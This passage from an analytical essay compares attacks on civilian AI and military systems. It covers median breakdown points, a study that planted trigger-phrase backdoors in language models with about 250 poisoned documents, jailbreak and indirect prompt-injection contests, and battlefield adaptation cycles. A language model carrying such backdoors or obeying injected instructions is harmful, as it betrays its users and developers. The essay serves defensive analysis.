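The example assumes that the error rates stay the same when the share of bad inputs changes, but real opponents try to change them. A disguise that cut the detector's success rate from 99 percent to 50 percent would let 50 times as many of a spammer's messages through, while sending twice as much undisguised spam would only double the number. The share of bad inputs is therefore a measure of how often opponents try, but it shows very little about how skilled they are.

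### A threshold at one half

Some calculations have an exact threshold. Suppose five sensors measure the distance to an aircraft and report 40, 41, 42, 43 and 44 kilometres. The mean (the ordinary average) and the median (the middle value when the readings are in order) are both 42. If an attacker takes over the last sensor and makes it report 1,044, the mean rises to 242 kilometres, but the median stays at 42.

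An attacker who controls two of the five sensors can move the median a little. If the attacker makes the two sensors with the lowest readings report enormous distances, the remaining genuine readings are 42, 43 and 44, and the median becomes 44, which is as far as the attacker can push it. An attacker who controls three sensors can set the median to any value.

The median of 2*k* + 1 readings stays within the range of the honest ones as long as no more than *k* of them, just under half, are false. In statistics, a method's *breakdown point* is the smallest proportion of false readings that can move its result any distance. The mean has the lowest possible breakdown point, because a single false reading is enough.

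Once half the sensors give false readings, no calculation can reliably find the true value without other information. Suppose half report 40 kilometres and the other half report 900. The readings are the same whichever half is false, so any rule that gives the right answer in one case will give the wrong answer in the other.

This boundary is the best candidate so far for a difference in kind based on the share of the input the attacker controls. More false readings cause somewhat larger errors until they reach the boundary, beyond which the attacker decides the answer.

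However, the boundary of one half doesn't separate military systems from civilian ones. Decoys exceeded it in the attack of 5–6 December but not over 2025 as a whole, and bots have exceeded it on the web. The boundary also doesn't apply to most of the systems in the first table. It matters for a median, which combines several measurements of the same thing, but a spam filter judges each message separately. Crossing one half makes no special difference to the detector in the previous example, which is right in 99 percent of its alarms whether 45 or 54 percent of inputs are bad.

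The boundary matters where a system does compare measurements, for example to estimate a position. Even then, counting the measurements can mislead. A spoofer that can imitate one navigation satellite can usually imitate several, so an attacker may go from controlling none of a receiver's signals to controlling all of them. Likewise, if five drones carry the same recognition model, their classifications of a painted truck aren't independent. Engineers can defend against this by adding a different kind of sensor, such as a camera that compares the ground with a map.

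Civilian systems can also lose their honest majority. Suppose a traffic app estimates the speed of cars on each road by taking the median of reports from phones there. On a motorway, one person with 20 phones would have almost no effect. On a quiet lane at night, those phones could supply nearly all the reports, and the app would show a traffic jam that wasn't there. This could happen even though the phones supply almost none of the app's total input, because the median for the lane only uses reports from that lane.

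### When 250 documents are enough

The success of some attacks depends on the number of bad inputs and hardly at all on their share of the total. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied this for data poisoning in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Earlier researchers had assumed that attackers needed to control a fixed percentage of a language model's training text, such as 0.1 percent. If so, larger models would be safer, because developers train them on more text and an attacker would have to supply more poisoned text.

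The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, and also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half or twice that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set to plant a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. Each poisoned document had up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens.

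To test the attack, they gave the models 300 prompts with and without the trigger and measured the perplexity of the replies, which is higher for less predictable text. An increase of more than 50 meant noticeably worse writing. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size.

For the largest model, those 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the training text. Under the older assumption of 0.1 percent, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length, some 600 times as many.

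Souly and colleagues then tested whether this held for attacks that didn't produce gibberish. They resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1 to 5 percent, but success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. In another experiment, they used fine-tuning, the later training that shapes how a model responds to users, to plant a trigger that made a model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

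One possible reason so much clean text offers so little protection is that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which makes up for the dilution. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the number of poisoned examples also mattered most when the researchers changed the amount of clean text and kept the same model. Another likely reason is that the clean documents don't contain the trigger, so nothing in them contradicts the rule that the model learns about it. With a median, by contrast, each honest reading counts against the false ones.

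For the same reason, 250 articles may not be enough to make a chatbot repeat a piece of propaganda as fact. The Pravda network's 40,000 archived pages are 160 times as many, but when its claims concern well-known events, the training text also contains reliable reports that contradict them. An obscure claim that no reliable report contradicts is more like the trigger phrase.

The experiments also implanted very limited behaviour, such as writing gibberish after a secret phrase, which is only a nuisance. More complicated behaviour might need more examples. The researchers did not test whether the backdoors would survive the full training that developers later give a commercial chatbot. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. The models were also much smaller than today's leading ones, and all were language models, so we can't infer from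 the results how many doctored pictures an enemy would need to corrupt a vehicle detector.

Still, the study is strong evidence that a small hostile share of the training data is not a sign of safety. One person could collect 250 web pages' worth of text. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27 percent of one widely used training set. That is roughly 1,700 times the share that was enough to poison their largest model.

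Commercial chatbots may be more exposed to this attack than many military systems. Anyone can publish pages that a chatbot's developer might collect, whereas an army's own footage is harder to reach. But an army that builds on a commercial language model inherits whatever was in that model's training data.

### Ten bad minutes in a year

An average share also hides when the misleading inputs arrive. Suppose a system receives a million inputs a year and 1,000 of them are false, so the yearly share is 0.1 percent. If the honest ones arrive at a steady rate, about 19 come in every ten minutes. An opponent who saves up all 1,000 false inputs and sends them in the same ten minutes would raise the share during that time to

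1,000 ÷ 1,019 ≈ 98 percent.

Russia concentrates its drones in this way to some extent. It launched an average of 166 a day in December 2025, but 653 in the attack of 5–6 December. According to Anokhin, attacks with more than 400 drones have usually come four or five times a month since the summer of 2025, mostly together with missiles. The share of decoys doesn't always rise on such nights. On 22–23 December, Russia launched 635 drones, and 37 percent were decoys, slightly less than the month's average. The number of objects defenders faced at once changed much more than the share that were decoys.

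Civilian attackers concentrate their efforts too. If a shop that normally takes 200 payments a day receives 5,000 card tests in an hour, nearly every payment in that hour is fraudulent. Fraud makes up a tiny part of the country's card spending, but that national figure would not help the shop's fraud detector.

In the extreme case, an opponent needs only one misleading input. A model with a backdoor can work properly for years until someone shows it the trigger. One false track on a radar screen can matter more than thousands of earlier tracks if it appears just as a crew has to decide whether to fire. In both cases, the opponent would have supplied almost none of the system's input over a year.

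A more useful measure would be the highest share of the input that an opponent can shape within the time operators have to correct a mistake. A bank can often refund a customer days after a fraudulent payment, so ten minutes of heavy fraud may be expensive but bearable. A crew defending a city against drones has to correct its mistakes before the drones arrive. Some civilian systems have no more time, as the flash crash of 2010 showed.

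## Do millions of jailbreak attempts press harder than a few state teams?

A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a chatbot to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Anyone with an account can try one, and a failed attempt wastes a few minutes. A state that wants to defeat a particular targeting system is more likely to pay a small team to prepare for months and attack once.

Many weak attempts can add up to more than one strong one. For *n* independent attempts with chance *p* each, the chance of at least one success is again 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Suppose a crowd makes 100,000 attempts, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance:

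1 − (1 − 0.00001)^100,000 ≈ 63 percent.

Now suppose a more skilled group makes 1,000 attempts, each with a 1 in 500 chance:

1 − (1 − 0.002)^1,000 ≈ 86 percent.

The skilled group makes a hundredth as many attempts as the crowd but does better because each attempt is 200 times as likely to work. When *p* is small, the result depends almost entirely on *n* × *p*, the average number of successes, which is 1 for the crowd and 2 for the skilled group.

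A team that attacks only once would need an 86 percent chance of success to match the skilled group. It might have odds that high if it has already failed thousands of times in private on a copy of the system.

The formula also counts any success as good enough. That is often reasonable for a public chatbot, because a single bad answer on any subject may embarrass its developer. But an army usually wants a particular mistake at a particular time, so most of the successes a crowd finds by luck would be useless to it.

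### Contests and bounties

Companies and governments pay people to attack AI models and report what they find, so there are good figures on attacks by large groups. Gray Swan, a US security company, runs public contests in which participants try to make models break their rules. Some contests involve *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page. This resembles an attack on a targeting system more than an ordinary jailbreak does, because an enemy also has to plant its material in what the targeting system reads.

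Bug bounties are similar, but they usually test one company's product. Anthropic has used them to look for universal jailbreaks, which work across many forbidden requests.

| Test | People | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's bounty on a prototype defence | 183 | Over 3,000 hours in two months | No universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic's public challenge, February 2025 | 339 | Over 300,000 chats in a week | One universal jailbreak |
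| Agent contest, March to April 2025 | Almost 2,000 | About 1.8 million attempts | Over 62,000 successes |
| Prompt injection contest, published 2026 | 464 | 271,588 attempts | 8,648 successes |

Anthropic counted a jailbreak of the prototype as universal only if it got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. The public challenge had eight levels, and four teams shared $55,000 in rewards, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. The two results don't prove that the larger crowd caused the different outcomes, because the participants attacked different versions of the defence.

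The "millions" in this comparison come from the agent contest. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that participants attacked 22 models and that about 3.4 percent of attempts worked. Indirect injection succeeded in 27 percent of sessions, compared with under 6 percent when participants addressed the model directly. The prizes totaled $171,800 (Gray Swan, 2025), which is less than 10 cents per attempt and under $3 per success.

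The later contest had a similar overall success rate of 3.2 percent, but the 13 models differed greatly. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports rates from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants had to make the agent take a harmful action and also keep its final reply from revealing it. But they could see the conversation they were interfering with and knew exactly which action they had to cause, information a real attacker would often have to find out first.

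Paid contests are also weak evidence of how often ordinary users attack chatbots. Participants competed for prizes, and those in the later contest averaged nearly 600 attempts each. No AI company appears to publish a count of the jailbreak attempts it receives from the public.

### When people copy one another

Real attempts aren't independent. Suppose the crowd's 100,000 attempts consist of 1,000 different ones, each pasted in by 100 people, and all the copies of an attempt succeed or fail together. The crowd then has only 1,000 real chances:

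1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1,000 ≈ 1 percent.

Copying here lowers the chance of a success from 63 percent to 1 percent, even though the developer still sees 100,000 attempts. But copying can also help a crowd, because people who study one another's near misses may find a working jailbreak sooner. The formula could therefore overestimate or underestimate the chance of a success.

Many attacks in the prompt injection contest were repetitive. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates but kept attacks that differed by a few words. One participant submitted 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. The researchers also found that a small number of skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. The attacks may therefore contain far fewer distinct ideas than one would expect from 464 participants.

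Their figures for Claude Opus 4.5 allow a rough check of the formula. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against it in 37 scenarios, or about 324 per scenario. If every attempt had had an independent 0.5 percent chance, the chance of at least one success in a given scenario would have been

1 − 0.995^324 ≈ 80 percent.

The crowd should then have succeeded in about 30 of the 37 scenarios. It succeeded in 13 and found nothing that worked on this model in the other 24. Some scenarios were probably harder than others, participants may have repeated what worked, and they didn't spread their attempts evenly. The published totals don't separate these causes, but they do show that an average success rate can mislead someone who needs the model to make one particular mistake.

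### What a few experts can do

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart, tested on requests for help with biological misuse. Finding a universal jailbreak took 10 minutes for the first model and more than seven hours for the second, roughly 40 times as long.

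The 40-fold difference is partly because the experts beat the first model with a weakness that was already public, whereas the second required a new attack. The seven hours also exclude the time they spent becoming experts. Davies says in *State of Jailbreaks* that his team at the institute had been doing this work for two years. UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours.

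Defences also vary between companies and types of request. Davies describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Some companies' newest models took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours. He attributes improvements mainly to companies' investment in defences, since more capable models are only slightly harder to attack. A small team can therefore save a lot of effort by choosing a weak target if any target will do, but an army facing one enemy air-defence system doesn't have that choice.

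By late 2025 UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, but the strongest defences have since held out longer. Before releasing Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic had UK AISI, the US government and others attack its safeguards for thousands of hours. None had found a universal jailbreak by 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Outside testers in a bounty programme also found none in over 1,000 hours, SecurityWeek reports. One hacker claimed a jailbreak soon after the launch, but Anthropic disputed that it was a real one, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

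Automation now lets a small team make many attempts. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes software from one laboratory that generated hundreds of thousands of attempts against Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, about as many as in the contest with 464 people. Both models resisted most of the attacks. If a state team can automate its attempts in the same way, it could make as many as a crowd does, at least against software that it can query or copy.

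The contest data also suggest that attackers benefit from practicing in private. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, the attacks on Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time. An attack that took hundreds of attempts to find may therefore have even odds of working the next time. Those odds are still below 86 percent, but a team could rehearse several such attacks and keep the most reliable one.

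The choice of practice target matters too. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44 to 81 percent of the time on each of the other models in the contest. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. A team that practises on a well-defended model may thus produce something that works almost anywhere, while thousands of successes against weak models may pose no threat to a strong one. (These are all language models, and a painted pattern that fools one camera system may transfer quite differently.)

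### Sharing a success or keeping it secret

As with a spam filter, a jailbreak that works for one user of a public chatbot will often work for others. The person who finds it can post it online, where others can use it without the skill needed to find it. The number of people who can cause harm may then grow from one to thousands in a day. UK AISI's 10-minute result shows how little time an expert needs once an attack is public.

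Sharing also makes an attack easier to detect. Suppose each use has a 1 percent chance of alerting the developer. The attack then has about a 90 percent chance of remaining undetected after 10 uses (0.99^10), but less than a 1 percent chance after 500. Someone who wants attention may not mind, since the attack has already served its purpose by then. But a state that finds a weakness in an enemy's targeting model has good reason to tell nobody and save it, like a reserve mode, until it matters most.

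Secrecy makes it hard for a state to know whether its attack still works. The state can't try the attack on the enemy's real system without risking discovery, and an ordinary software update may remove the weakness even if the enemy never noticed it. The state team might learn this only in battle, whereas a hundred people collaborating on a jailbreak would soon discover that it had stopped working.

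Bounties give members of the public who find jailbreaks a reason to report them to the developer instead of publishing them. In 2025 Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak. A state team would have little interest in such an offer because the weakness is more useful to its government unpatched.

Even a narrow success can affect every user. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. The company understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique had exposed a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but by its account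 one limited technique led to all its customers losing access, and the technique didn't have to spread for that to happen.

### What the crowd teaches the defender

The two models were back by 1 July. Fable 5 had a new classifier, a separate model that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). One report had given the developer enough information to build this defence. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once, but a developer can ban an account long before its hundredth suspicious request.

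Contests supply far more material than a single report. The prompt injection contest produced over 8,600 successes and about 263,000 failures. The organisers gave each participating company the data on its own models, and gave the full set to UK AISI and to CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* says the agency will use the data to improve its security tests. The failures are also useful because they show which defences people are trying to get around.

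Defences trained on attacks can work very well on average. Anthropic reports that its first generation of classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. Those classifiers learned from artificial examples written to fit a set of rules, so a developer doesn't need many real attackers to get started. Having many attackers is more useful for finding attacks the developer didn't think of.

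Learning from attacks also produces false positives. Anthropic deliberately blocks many harmless requests about computer security because they resemble dangerous ones, which it calls a safety margin. A user whose harmless question is blocked can rephrase it or ask another model. If a drone's recognition model had a similar margin and accepted only vehicles that look very clearly like tanks, the drone would miss real tanks, which is part of what the enemy wants.

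The crowd may be getting less useful as the work becomes harder. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the best performer on Gray Swan's original platform was a Melbourne lawyer with a knack for tricking chatbots. Attacking agents takes more technical skill. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, said that fewer people were now both able and willing to do it, although the platform still had a community of about 15,000. The company's October 2026 contest offered $300,000 in prizes, more than seven times as much as the contest with 464 participants.

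### Can military test teams supply the practice?

A targeting system may face very few serious attacks before the one that matters, so its developers have few examples to learn from and little idea how vulnerable it is. Suppose a test team makes ten independent attacks at each of the four events in the first phase of DARPA's SABER exercises, and all 40 fail. Even if each attack had a 7 percent chance of succeeding, all 40 would fail about one time in 20. If 12,000 independent attacks on a chatbot all failed, the same reasoning would put the success rate below about 0.025 percent.

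Defence officials can reply that test teams will make up for the missing attackers. This reply has merit. UK AISI's small group of experts beat every system it tested up to late 2025, so a large number of attackers isn't essential. A test team can also have the model's parameters, the design documents and the operators' manuals, which the enemy may lack. Software can now generate attacks in large numbers too. According to *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI built an AI attacker called GPT-Red to harden GPT-5.6 against prompt injection and decided that it worked too well to release. An army could run a similar program against its own planning assistant day and night without an enemy seeing the results.

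This works best when the system takes in text or files, because a program can generate and judge thousands of attempts in an afternoon. It is much less convincing for a drone's camera. RAND's printed patches performed far worse outdoors than in digital tests, and Woo and Lee found that digital tests picked the wrong design. Testing whether a painted truck fools a drone requires painting a truck and flying the drone, preferably in several kinds of weather. Simulation can narrow the choice of patterns, but it can't supply a thousand realistic attempts.

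Test teams can also miss weaknesses that outsiders find. A technique for jailbreaking Fable 5 surfaced after thousands of hours of testing. The reported technique was narrow, so it didn't contradict Anthropic's claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, but it shows that tests can find no universal jailbreak and still leave other weaknesses open. CAISI advises that tests must keep adapting, because a system that resists known attacks may still fail against new ones.

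Secrecy makes it harder for an army to use outside testers. It probably wouldn't give the lawyer from Melbourne access to a classified targeting model, and the people it can clear may have similar training and think of similar attacks. In civilian AI, Gray Swan already runs private contests for companies, sometimes on models without their usual safeguards, with vetted participants who sign confidentiality agreements. An army could run similar contests with a larger and more varied group than its own staff, though each added participant could leak a weakness to the enemy.

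No armed force appears to publish how many attacks its test teams make on its AI systems or how many succeed, so some military models may be attacked more often in testing than outsiders suppose. On the public evidence, test teams could probably make up for much of the lack of public attacks on military language models, especially those built on commercial models that the public has already attacked. For sensors and weapons in the field, test teams can provide some attacks to learn from, but far fewer than the developer of a popular chatbot gets from the public.

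## How fast do attackers and defenders adapt?

Practice against a test team prepares a system only for the attacks that the team thought of. When a real opponent tries something else, the damage depends on how long the new attack keeps working. The attacker changes something, the defender notices, engineers build a remedy, and the remedy has to reach every system in use. (The attacker here is whoever tries to make a system fail, so a Russian jammer is the attacker even when the system is a Ukrainian shell on its way to a Russian gun.)

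Zhang and colleagues estimate how long each step takes for military AI.

| Step | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Noticing the attack | Highly variable; depends on luck, spot checks and statistical alerts |
| Developing a software patch or new tactics | Days to weeks |
| Sending out a software update | Hours |
| Training personnel | Weeks |

The speed of adaptation depends mostly on the slowest step. Suppose an army takes 60 days to notice that a new paint scheme fools its drones, 10 days to retrain the model and half a day to send out the update. Halving the retraining time would shorten the total from 70.5 days to 65.5, while halving the time to notice would shorten it to 40.5.

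A defender who sees few results takes a long time to notice a change. Suppose a drone that used to hit half its targets now hits one in ten. If its crews see the outcomes of ten attacks and count at most one hit, they can be fairly sure that something has changed, because a drone that still hit half its targets would do that badly only about 1 percent of the time (11 ÷ 1,024). But crews that can confirm only two outcomes a week need five weeks to collect ten.

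Zhang and colleagues consider it often trivial to update a model against a specific example of an attack once someone has detected it. The attacker can then switch to a different pattern, which the defender has to detect in turn. In Breaking Defense's 2019 article *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, Shane Shaneman of Carnegie Mellon University argued that engineers should keep adjusting a model's parameters, because a fixed model gives the other side time to find its weaknesses. An army could do this without waiting for evidence of an attack. But someone has to test each new version before soldiers trust it with a weapon, and small adjustments may not help much, because attacks often transfer between similar models.

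Zhang and colleagues compare the problem with the radar contest of the Second World War, in which the Allied and Axis powers kept finding ways to defeat each other's devices. They conclude that an army must quickly recognise when the enemy has defeated a device, withdraw it and issue a new one. Withdrawal is easy to overlook, but it matters because soldiers who keep trusting a defeated device may be worse off than those without one.

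### Satellite-guided shells and bombs

The Excalibur is an American 155-millimetre artillery shell that steers by GPS. It isn't an AI system, but it depends on an input that an enemy can corrupt, and there are figures for its performance when an enemy did so. In 2014 DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, reported that the shell was 97 percent reliable in tests. Its makers designed it to land within 10 metres of the target.

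In 2024 The Washington Post obtained confidential Ukrainian assessments of the shell's performance in the war. According to the assessments, more than half of the shells hit their targets in early 2023, but fewer than 10 percent did several months later. The assessments attributed the fall to Russian jamming, but its size is uncertain because gunners fired far fewer shells late in the period and nobody observed where many of them landed.

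In this case the defender noticed the problem but didn't get a fix. A senior Ukrainian official said that Kyiv reported the failures to Washington and received no response. The United States then stopped supplying the shells, but by then most Ukrainian gunners had abandoned them, partly because each one needed time-consuming calculations and programming. An American defence official denied that bureaucracy had slowed the response and said that fixes sometimes came within hours or days, but gave no examples.

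The JDAM, a guided bomb dropped from aircraft, went through a full cycle of countermeasure and fix, then part of a second. Its arrival in February 2023 surprised Russia, but within weeks jamming was making bombs miss by 20 metres to more than a kilometre. The United States and the manufacturers delivered a more resistant version in May. Russia stepped up its countermeasures over the summer, and the hit rate reached its lowest point in July. Each side took roughly two or three months to answer the other. The hit rate was still above 60 percent for much of the year, so a countermeasure can reduce a weapon's accuracy without making it useless.

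Other weapons resisted jamming better, without anyone having to adapt them quickly. Nearly 90 percent of GBU-39s, a smaller American bomb, hit their targets. Britain's Storm Shadow cruise missile was less vulnerable to jamming because it also compares the ground below with a stored map. Ukrainian officials still expected the weapons that worked in 2024 to lose much of their effect within a year.

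### Drones and jammers in Ukraine

Estimates of the current pace range from weeks to months. Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, is quoted in CSIS's *Technological Evolution on the Battlefield* describing a six-week learning cycle. Samuel Bendett, an American drone expert quoted by the think tank CEPA, puts the cycle for drones and defences against them at two weeks to three months. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army based on 38 interviews, gives four to six weeks for major changes to long-range drones, with smaller changes in between. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) divides the development of aerial drones into eight phases over four years, averaging six months each.

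These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. A new antenna may take two weeks, while a new generation of drones takes six months.

Drone makers can change radio frequencies cheaply, but the enemy then has to buy more jammers, which can be expensive. In 2023 small attack drones mostly used two bands, at 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025 they used frequencies from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, and Molloy reports that neither side's jammers could cover the whole range along the front. Similarly, in navigation, Kostiuk and colleagues write that better Russian satellite receivers pushed jamming crews towards spoofing and corrupted data, and that drones steered by cable or camera then made those methods less effective too.

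Some of the fastest responses took longer to prepare than it appears. On 7 March 2024 the Ukrainian radio expert Serhiy Beskrestnov reported that Russian drones were trailing fibre-optic cables, which carry the pilot's commands and can't be jammed. Ukrainians copied the idea a week later, but mass production took far longer. A Ukrainian manufacturer told Molloy that his company had already built such a drone in 2022, when 500 metres of cable cost $1,000, and that production of the fibre grew only in 2024 and 2025.

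An army can also adapt by using less technology. According to CSIS, the Russian army began moving supplies with donkeys and horses as AI-enabled drones became good at finding armoured vehicles. The animals may be safer because a model trained only on vehicles wouldn't identify them as targets, though a shortage of trucks could also explain their use.

SpaceX caused one of the largest sudden changes on 1 February 2026, when it blocked Russian users in Ukraine from Starlink, its satellite internet service. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* reports that this reduced Russia's ability to hit supply lines at long range, and that Russian forces began looking for substitutes. SpaceX could do this without sending anything to the front because it controls the service centrally.

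#### Jet-powered drones

The best recent figures are for Russia's jet-powered attack drones. In the spring of 2026 Ukraine was shooting down large numbers of slower drones with cheap interceptors. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia is bolting jammers onto its Shahed drones*, Russia fitted jammers to some of its drones to fend off the interceptors, although a senior Ukrainian official played this down. The faster jet-powered drones worked better. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) counts about 350 of them in June and 1,500 in July, and says Ukraine's leaders failed to anticipate them.

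Ukrainian officials have since reported steady improvement. *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (Fenbert, 2026) gives the rates for September and December, and *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (Armed Forces of Ukraine, 2026) gives the October rate. The November figures are the weekly ones Vivdych reported.

| Period in 2026 | Jet-powered drones launched | Share stopped | Escaped per day |
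|---|---|---|---|
| September | 2,730 | about 55% | about 41 |
| October | not given separately | 66% | – |
| 22–28 November | 1,126 | 77% | about 36 |
| Early December | not given | at least 80% | – |

In one week in November, 255 drones escaped. Muchitsch (2026), in *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons*, calculates that between 450 and 563 would have escaped at the summer's rates. He concludes that Ukraine had eroded much of the advantage by the time Russian factories had expanded production.

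However, the number that escaped each day fell only from about 41 to about 36, because Russia launched 161 a day in that week compared with 91 in September. One week may not be typical, but an attacker can evidently make up for a better defence by sending more.

The improvement may also be fragile. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said that F-16s shoot down 40 percent of the jet-powered drones that Ukraine destroys, and that they are short of missiles. If the missiles ran out, the interception rate could fall without any adaptation by Russia. CFR's *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* quotes a description of Ukrainian products going from prototype to the front "within weeks", but Ukraine took from June to December to raise its interception rate for jet-powered drones from roughly half to four-fifths.

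Most of these cases involve engines, radios and cables. They don't show how long an attack keeps working on a recognition model before its developers retrain it, and no army appears to publish that figure.

### Spam, payments and malware

Email providers and payment companies run their software centrally, as SpaceX does, so a retrained filter protects customers as soon as the company switches it on, and no one has to update each device by hand. Comparable figures for the whole cycle are harder to find. Public figures on spam, card fraud and malware more often measure how much defenders blocked than how long a new attack worked before they stopped it. Without those times, we can't calculate exactly how much faster a bank adapts than an air-defence unit.

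The defender's slowest step is likely to be collecting enough examples of a new attack. When Lowd and Meek retrained their spam filters, they added 5,000 recent messages. Suppose a spammer sends a million disguised messages a day and one recipient in a thousand reports one. The provider would have 5,000 reported examples in five days, or in half a day if the spammer sent ten million messages a day. Large campaigns are therefore easier to notice, while an attacker who sends a few dozen messages may never supply enough examples.

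For banks, the slow step is often finding out which payments were fraudulent. A cardholder may not see an 88-cent test charge until the monthly statement arrives, and may ignore it even then. The bank has far more data than a drone crew, but it learns of some fraud weeks late.

Malware writers who use private scanning services can test and revise their code several times before an antivirus company begins to respond. The company starts only after the finished version has reached a victim and someone has noticed it.

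Two other civilian cases have usable dates. After the Christchurch attack in 2019, people produced edited copies of the attack video within hours, and Facebook added soundtrack matching to detect them within days. In 2026, Anthropic took at most 19 days to bring back Claude Fable 5 with a new classifier. That time includes its dealings with the US government, so building the classifier may have taken less.

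As Zhang and colleagues recommend, Anthropic also withdrew the beaten system while it prepared a replacement. This hurt the company and its customers, but an army that switched off its air defences for 19 days could lose a city.

### Secrets kept for war

Armed forces can prepare changes in advance and hide them. A radar might have a reserve mode, a set of frequencies it never uses in peacetime, so that the enemy has no recordings for designing a jammer. An army can also keep a new decoy in a warehouse or a new jamming technique off the air.

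Peacetime tests therefore understate the opponent. Suppose an air-defence program recognises 95 percent of the decoys in its tests but only 30 percent of a type that the enemy has never shown. If half the decoys in the first week of a war are of the hidden type, the program recognises

0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 30 = 62.5 percent.

A test team can invent decoys of its own, but it can't know how closely they resemble the hidden ones.

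By 1942 the British knew that strips of metal foil dropped from aircraft would fill German radar screens with false echoes, but they held the foil back for more than a year, largely because they feared that Germany would copy it. Germany had developed the same thing and kept it secret for the same reason. British bombers first used the foil over Hamburg in July 1943 and threw the city's defences into confusion. German fighters changed their tactics within weeks, and by early 1944 many carried a new radar that the existing foil barely affected.

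Reserve modes don't explain every wartime surprise. The Excalibur shell worked reasonably well at first and got worse over several months. If Russia had saved a ready-made countermeasure, the shell should have failed from the start, so it looks more like Russia learned to counter it during those months.

Hackers keep similar secrets. A *zero-day* is a software flaw that the maker doesn't know about and so has had no days to fix. The US National Security Agency reportedly used one in Microsoft Windows for years without telling the company. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and a group called the Shadow Brokers published the agency's attack tool in April. In May, criminals or spies used the tool to spread WannaCry, a program that locked hundreds of thousands of computers, including many in British hospitals. Many organisations still had not installed the patch by then. Distributing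 a fix can be the slowest step for civilians too, when customers have to update their own machines.

Zero-days and reserve modes both lose much of their value once the other side has seen them, and tests based on known attacks miss both. A hacker can buy the target software and practise on it in private, but an army can seldom try a reserve mode on the enemy's equipment. A zero-day is harder to keep secret in one respect, because the flaw is in someone else's product and anyone who finds it can report it. A reserve mode is in its owner's equipment and can stay secret until a spy steals it or a war begins.

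Timing is the more important difference. Hackers are always using a few zero-days, so civilian defenders get regular practice against attacks they have never seen. Armies have reason to reveal their reserve modes together in the first days of a war, when the other side has the least time to respond. The parallel would be closer if a state saved dozens of zero-days and used them all against banks and power companies on the day it went to war.

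### Speed and surprise

A defender's speed matters only in relation to the attacker's. If the attacker introduces a new trick every *A* days and the defender needs *D* days to stop each one, the defender is exposed for *D* ÷ *A* of the time, up to 100 percent. A defender who needs 10 days is exposed a third of the time to an attacker who changes tricks every 30 days, and all the time to one who changes every week.

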